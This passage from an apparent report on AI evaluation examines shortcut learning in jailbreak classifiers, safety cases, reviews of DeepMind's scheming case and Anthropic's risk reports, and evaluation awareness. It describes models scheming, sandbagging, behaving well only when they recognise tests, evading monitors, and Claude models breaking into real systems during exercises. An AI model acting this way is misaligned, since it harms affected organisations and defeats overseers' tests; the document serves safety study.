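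SNLI's builders published their instructions to crowd workers, so a rule requiring them to describe their data would have changed little. Bean and colleagues ask builders to verify the quality of all items, but each of SNLI's faulty pairs is correctly labelled when checked on its own. Their rule about confounders comes closer, though following it would have hinted at the fault at most. A builder who compared a model's errors with the words in each hypothesis would have found the pattern, but only after suspecting the wording. Developers who follow STREAM could satisfy its item on testing conditions by removing the premise, which could expose the fault, or by changing something irrelevant to it.

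No single standard fully covers the pooled jailbreak datasets. An info sheet should have revealed the prompts that appear in more than one dataset. Model cards report results by groups of people, not by dataset. STREAM is currently limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, and its criteria for test construction cover the number and type of items but not how labels are distributed across sources. Neither would have revealed the main fault, that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one label. Developers would have disclosed it if they had followed item 20b from the medical standard. Fomin did publish each dataset's size and malicious share, so outsiders can calculate how well a rule based on the source alone would perform.

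### A short report form

Six lines of results would close most of these gaps if developers had to run the tests and couldn't skip them by reporting "not examined". The last column uses results from earlier cases to show what would have appeared on each line beside a headline score.

| Line | What the developer reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels by source | Positive and negative examples from each source | Pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH |
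| 2. Source-only baseline | Score of a rule that knows only the source | AUC of 0.86, against 0.931 for the pneumonia model |
| 3. Partial-input baseline | Score of a model trained without a necessary part of the input | 67.0% on SNLI, against 78.2% for the original model |
| 4. Worst source-held-out score | Lowest score on a source absent from training, with the number of examples | AUC of 0.655 on BIPIA, against 0.996 in cross-validation |
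| 5. Conflict items | Score where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer | 4% to 16% for BERT on HANS, against 84% on MultiNLI |
| 6. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate | Detection rate at a threshold chosen in advance | 18.9% at a 1% rate for a deception probe with an AUC of 0.979 |

Line 2 takes no training. The developer gives every example a score equal to the share of positives in its source. Let P be the fraction of all positives that come from a given source, N the fraction of all negatives that come from it, and L the fraction of negatives that come from sources with a lower share of positives. If no two sources have the same share, then

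AUC = sum over all sources of P × (L + N/2).

For example, a collection might contain one dataset of 400 attacks, one of 500 harmless prompts, and a mixed one with 100 of each. The attack dataset has P = 0.8, L = 1 and N = 0, so it contributes 0.8. The mixed one has P = 0.2, L = 0.833 and N = 0.167, so it contributes 0.183. The harmless dataset has no positives and contributes nothing, so the total is 0.983. A developer who advertised an AUC of 0.98 on this collection would give no evidence that the classifier can recognise an attack.

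Good results on lines 2 and 4 don't show that a model learned the right concept, because a shortcut may also work on data from new sources, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. Line 5 is included for this reason. It is the hardest line to fill in because someone has to name the suspected cue. A developer with no conflict items should have to write "none tested", so that readers at least know the question is open.

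The lowest of many scores also tends to be low by chance. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks from every source, and the developer tests it on 17 sources with 20 attacks each. The detector has a 79% chance of catching 65% or fewer of the attacks from at least one source. Readers therefore need the number of examples behind the worst score, and preferably the scores for all sources.

For line 6, the developer should fix the threshold on development data and then report the false-positive rate on each new source as well. MTK's rate rose sharply on prompts from real users. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

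### What the form would cost

Developers can fill in lines 1, 2 and 6 from labels and scores they already have, as long as they recorded where each example came from. Line 3 takes one extra training run. Line 4 takes one run per source, which is easy for a probe but could be impractical for a large model. Developers of a large model could instead keep a few whole sources out of training, though that leaves less training data. Creating 100 conflict items would take a few hours at the pace Gardner and colleagues reported, plus the time to check them.

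Publishing the results may also help attackers, since a table showing which attacks a jailbreak classifier misses would help them choose one. For weapons-related tests, which pose a similar problem, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. The same arrangement would work for lines 4 and 5.

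*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as one possible barrier to its use. Reporting six numbers takes less work than reporting 40 items, but the numbers would add to the existing checklists, since readers also need to know who the patients were and how doctors made the diagnosis.

### Completing a checklist without following it

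*Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* checked brain tumour papers from 2018 to 2021 against the CLAIM checklist and found that they reported an average of only 20 of its 42 items, ranging from 10 to 31. Many of those papers predate CLAIM, which appeared in 2020, so they are better evidence of what authors leave out when they have no checklist than of whether they ignore one.

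A higher score can also mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for detecting disease around dental implants, the studies met an average of 73.3% of the items on the CLAIM checklist. They consistently reported their aims, model designs and funding, but none tested its model on outside data or described the patients in each part of its dataset. The average hides these omissions because a funding statement counts as much as an external test. Average accuracy hides a failure on conflict items for the same reason.

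A well-documented study can still be unsound. All 62 COVID-19 papers in the final group of the 2021 review had passed a minimum standard of documentation, based partly on CLAIM, yet the reviewers found a high risk of bias in 55 of them. But the documentation allowed the reviewers to find that risk, which is a fair argument for requiring it.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers on an info sheet without the code and data, and that wrong answers may give reviewers false assurance. They argue that a precise claim is still easier to challenge than no claim. They also tried the sheet on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have detected every error. This is weak evidence, because they already knew what the errors were. The original researchers didn't know, and might have filled in the same sheet with confident but wrong answers.

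If developers also published a file with the source, label and score of every test example, outsiders could check lines 1, 2 and 6 by recomputing them, without seeing any X-rays or prompts. Developers could still game the other lines by choosing an easy source to hold out, treating two departments of a hospital as one source, or writing conflict items for a cue they know the model ignores. Having someone else make those choices would prevent this. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that, where possible, impartial third parties build the dataset, keep part of it secret and run the evaluation. They add that fields that work this way have tended to fixate on a single accuracy figure.

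## Test scores as evidence in safety cases for deployment

After completing its tests, a developer still has to decide whether the results justify releasing the system. Some industries base such decisions on a safety case, in which operators argue, with evidence, that they have met a goal set by regulators. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire, and offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own.

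Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge critics who point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work. Industries have adopted the approach mostly because it looks sensible. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 also highlighted the danger that safety cases become mere paperwork.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a strict version of the safety case. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) describes it as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim about the system, such as "this autopilot is safe to use on this aircraft". Arguments break the claim into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted risk. If the smaller claims are all true, the claim above them should have to be true. Side-claims state the conditions a step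 depends on.

The method separates what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. For example, a developer might start with the measured claim "We ran the required software tests and found no errors" and want to reach the useful claim "The program has no unreachable code." To do that, the developer needs a theory of why that kind of test reveals that kind of fault.

A defeater is a specific doubt about any part of the tree. It may be a reason to think that a claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it. The developer has to refute each defeater with further argument and evidence, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so later reviewers can see which doubts someone has already considered. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for defeaters because people who build a safety case tend to notice the evidence in its favour.

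They also write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements, and that the failures came from the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, a classifier that learned a shortcut can meet the requirement expressed in its labelled examples without doing what its builders wanted.

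### The claim that a classifier catches nearly all attacks

Suppose a company wants to protect a chatbot with Fomin's jailbreak probe for Llama-3.1-8B. The company's safety case might cite the probe's score on mosscap, a collection made up entirely of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The probe catches nearly all attacks on our chatbot |
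| Useful claim | It misses about 5 of every 1,000 attacks |
| Side-claim | Attacks on our chatbot resemble the test prompts in every way that affects the probe |
| Measured claim | It flagged 99.5% of 27,728 test prompts, all of them attacks |

The measured claim is true, and with so many prompts its sampling error is negligible. The side-claim is the weak point. The probe had trained on other prompts from mosscap, so a reviewer could raise this defeater: "The probe recognises the style of the collections in its training data, so it will miss attacks written in other styles."

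In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, a probe trained without mosscap caught 79.4% of mosscap prompts, so it missed 206 per 1,000. If the chatbot faced ten such attacks a day, the probe would miss about two a day at that rate, compared with one every 20 days at the held-in rate. Fomin measured the held-in score on mosscap's official test set and the held-out score on a pool of 10,114 prompts. Both sets contain the same kind of attack, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a fortyfold increase in misses.

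The lower score is enough to reject the top claim for attacks from a new source like this one, whatever the cause. It doesn't prove that the probe learned the wrong concept, because leaving out mosscap also removed most of the password attacks from which the probe could have learned. To refute the defeater, the company would need results like these:

| Evidence | Result that would answer the defeater |
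|---|---|
| Whole collections left out of training | Detection stays near 99.5% on each |
| Attacks rewritten as harmless requests in the same style | The alarms stop |
| The same attacks rewritten in a different style | The alarms continue |
| Attacks found on the company's own service by other means | Detection stays near 99.5% at the threshold the company uses |

Judging by Fomin's other collections, the first of these results seems unattainable. Six of those collections contain only attacks, and the probe's detection rate varied greatly depending on which of the six was left out of training.

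| Collection left out | Prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% |
| mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% |
| yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% |

The average is 73%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between collections. A company that wants to predict performance on a new source therefore has a sample of six collections, even though the table covers more than 23,000 prompts. Another 10,000 prompts from mosscap would hardly improve the prediction.

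The data support the narrower claim that, at a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches about 79% of password-extraction attempts from a collection it was not trained on and wrongly flags about 7% of prompts from unfamiliar harmless collections. The claim has to include the threshold because, at 0.9, the false-positive rate falls to 3.7% and detection of these attacks falls to about 69%. The company could use these figures to work out how many alarms its staff would have to review and how many attacks another protection would have to stop.

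Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding such protections when developers can't fully verify a component, but they warn against assuming that two protections fail independently. If a second detector also missed 206 of every 1,000 attacks, and its misses were unrelated to the probe's, about 42 would get past both. If both detectors relied on the same shortcut, as many as 206 could get through.

The top claim also depends on the classifier running. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that the company had disclosed a gap in its classifier coverage that went unnoticed for eleven months. Testing the classifier's accuracy could not have revealed this gap, which led the company to revise its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk.

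### An external review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how its developers run and monitor it. DeepMind then used test results to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, so failing the tests counted as evidence of safety.

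In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them, to avoid influencing one another. They then looked for reasons each step might fail (defeaters), drew up their own model of the system, traced ways it could cause harm, and wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the original conclusion doesn't follow. They used the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield helped create, so the review isn't an independent test of it.

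DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including the possibility that the tests were too narrow or that the model had recognised them. The reviewers praise the safety case for being unusually explicit, but they criticise DeepMind for leaving these doubts unresolved without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

One objection in their counter-case on evaluations is that the tests cover too little. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests. The count matters when someone combines the results. If each failure were three times as likely in a model without the ability as in a model with it, eleven independent failures would favour inability by about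 177,000 to 1, and three would favour it by 27 to 1.

The stealth tests have a similar weakness. The reviewers consider two of the five informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to get past a monitoring classifier. A model might fail a third test, a long strategic task, simply because it plans badly. The reviewers think the remaining two point slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

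A model can also fail a test for several reasons. It may lack awareness, it may have noticed the configuration file but lacked the skill to change it, or it may have sandbagged, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind did not try to rule out sandbagging. The objection is fair, since a model that understood the purpose of the test could get the same score as one that understood nothing. But the two explanations needn't be equally likely. Sandbagging requires a model to have both the ability being tested and a reason to hide it, and the reviewers present no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged.

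DeepMind mainly tested the model itself. The reviewers' diagram of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. A model that can't discover facts about its situation in a short test might later get them from its instructions or stored notes.

### How expected the evidence would be if the claim were false

One way to measure the strength of evidence in Assurance 2.0 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

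support = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

The result is roughly zero for a 99.5% held-in score when the alternative is a shortcut that works on the same data.

Barrett and colleagues made this comparison for each of DeepMind's main claims but expressed the results in words.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
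| The model does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks enough awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

In both branches, the claim about the model's abilities has weaker support than the claim about its test results. The reviewers gave no numbers because they considered the probabilities highly subjective and the tests too interdependent to be added together. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them look at it from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". This counts somewhat against using the method to settle disputes, because two reviewers could reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

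Some of the review's other points are weaker than its criticism of the tests. To show that ordinary oversight can fail, it cites a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Their other main example, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, does exceed that threshold.

The reviewers also held the case to the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review doesn't include a response from the company. The review describes the shortcomings as typical of the field rather than specific to DeepMind.

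### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic bases its safety argument on more than one kind of test. An early version of that argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. According to ai.rud.is, the company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

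Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. These include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows of is unlikely to do much harm, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds it doesn't know of. Another claim is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with its earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of these four lines of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

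METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

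Bloomfield and Rushby point out that judging how safe a system is differs from judging how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Both judgements are needed. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 5%. The most likely risk is 0.01%, but the expected risk is about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

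METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable. An argument based on limited capabilities can be sound in July and unsound by the following spring, even if the alignment test results stay the same.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback led to minor changes but did not affect their conclusions. That makes interference with this review unlikely, although readers would not learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

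METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that further improvement would hardly show.

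Earlier reviews seem to have led to changes in the reports. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic sent a revised report in March. METR's May review of a report on automated research also has two versions, for a similar reason. A developer that has to answer an outsider's doubts before publication is doing roughly what Assurance 2.0 recommends, even if neither side calls the doubts "defeaters".

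### When signs of a test are the cue

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, creates the same problem as a chest drain or an Enron email, with the test setting as the cue. The intended rule is "behave well", but a model can earn the same score with the shortcut "behave well when the situation looks like a test". The conflict items, which would distinguish the two rules, are situations in which the model believes its actions have real effects, and developers can only approximate those in a test.

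Evaluation awareness can also make a model family appear to improve when its behaviour outside tests has not changed. In the made-up example below, a newer model behaves exactly as badly as its predecessor whenever it classifies a situation as real, and differs only in being better at recognising tests.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it recognises | 80% | 95% |
| Bad behaviour in tests it recognises | 0.5% | 0.5% |
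| Bad behaviour when a situation seems real | 10% | 10% |
| Bad behaviour measured across all tests | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The measured rate falls by more than half, although users would see no improvement. A model that had become safer could produce the same result, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the two cases.

Researchers disagree over a real case of this kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from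 11% to 35%.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. The organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Matched tests could help decide between these explanations. Testers would give the models the same tasks, tools and temptations in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. The newer models should behave well in both versions if training explains the improvement, but worse in the version with fewer signs if awareness explains it. Comparing ordinary runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would provide weaker evidence, because the runs may differ in other ways and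 a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's risk report lists, among the limits of its own argument, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. DeepMind had also named evaluation awareness as a reason its tests might underestimate a model. Disclosing this possibility is candid but does not rule it out.

### Real systems that models treated as a simulation

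Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that accidentally tested for the opposite mistake. During evaluations, an outside partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

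These incidents are unplanned conflict items, in which the instructions indicated a simulation, other evidence indicated a real target, and the models acted on the instructions. They also show that a model doesn't always behave better when it believes it is being tested. That belief may encourage good behaviour in a test of honesty, but in a hacking exercise it may remove a reason for restraint, since nobody can be harmed in a simulation. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use, depending on the test.

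It is harder to say how far the false instructions excuse the models. Someone told that a building was an empty film set might also break a window, but we would expect them to stop when they saw people inside. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents about its models before the incidents, but its tests hadn't shown what they would lead to.

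A search for incidents can also miss some of them. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). That scan left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, and the company noticed this only while preparing material for METR. It found the fourth incident in the omitted transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first filter, and found no further cases as serious as these.

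The larger scan found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small check. A scan that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The known cases may also have been easier to find than any unknown ones, since an earlier search had already found most of them. The result is good evidence that incidents this serious were rare in those records, but much weaker evidence that there were only four.

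### When a test result stops a release

Test results can also count against a release. For example, a developer might shelve a new model because it deceived the testers and went beyond its authorised tasks during alignment tests.

A bad result on a safety test, such as deception, is usually stronger evidence than a good one. A model that hides its faults during tests can earn a good score, but it has no obvious reason to fake deception. The main alternative explanation for a bad result is that the model treated the test as a game with nothing at stake. If a developer held back the model because of such a result, it would lose time and revenue but wouldn't expose anyone to harm.

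A developer's decision to act on a failed safety test, even to its own disadvantage, would show that it takes the results seriously and that its tests can detect some faults. It wouldn't show what share of faulty models the tests catch. To estimate that, the developer would need to run the tests on models with known faults, as in audits of models trained to have hidden objectives. If a developer retrains a failed model until it passes the same tests, those tests lose some of their value, because the retraining may have removed only the signs of the fault that the tests detect, and not the fault itself. Tests that played no part in the retraining would give better evidence.

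### Black-box testing and several partial lines of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of behavioural tests could be enough for a system capable of severe harm. Nobody understands in detail how large models work, so developers have to rely on black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing, attempts to provoke failures and similar checks deliver "very low confidence".

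For the most serious aircraft failures, engineers aim for a probability below one in a billion per hour. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. An AI developer could accumulate those hours in 125 days by running a million copies of a model. But the results are good evidence of safety in deployment only if the test conditions match those in use. If all million copies recognise the test, or rely on the same shortcut, running them for longer adds almost no evidence.

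They also argue that analysis can give stronger assurance than testing. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That is a better argument than a calculation that a core with enough material is very unlikely to form an explosive arrangement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) similarly argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI that amount to saying the developer looked for problems before release and found none.

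For large language models, no developer can yet offer an argument like the one about fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their usual process is hard to apply to general-purpose models because nobody knows in advance how they will be used. A company that must decide this month whether to release a model can reject it, limit what it may do, or combine the imperfect evidence it has. Anthropic combines evidence and adds safeguards, which is sound in principle. Four lines of evidence that each favour safety by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 81 to 1 if they were independent.

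The checks in a safety case may not be independent. Suppose a case relies on four checks, and there is a 20% chance that a misaligned model would pass them all for a single shared reason, such as recognising every test. Even if the checks are otherwise independent, the chance that it passes all four is then about 21%, and the combined evidence favours safety by less than 5 to 1. Adding more checks with the same weakness could not raise the ratio above 5 to 1.

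A different kind of evidence can help more than another test of the same kind. An analysis of the training process doesn't depend on how a model behaves under observation, so evaluation awareness can't directly inflate its results. Experience with earlier models includes their behaviour in real use, although their successors may be better at recognising tests. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models can show how often an assessment misses the kinds of fault that researchers know how to create. Limits on a model's permissions reduce the harm it could do even if every test was misleading, provided someone checks that the limits are in force.

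Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make the stronger case about what behavioural tests alone can establish, but the developers have a reasonable answer about how to decide without certainty. That answer requires them to state how their lines of evidence could fail together. Listing evaluation awareness as a limitation in a risk report identifies one such failure, but readers also need to know which of the report's claims would still hold if that limitation turned out to be real.
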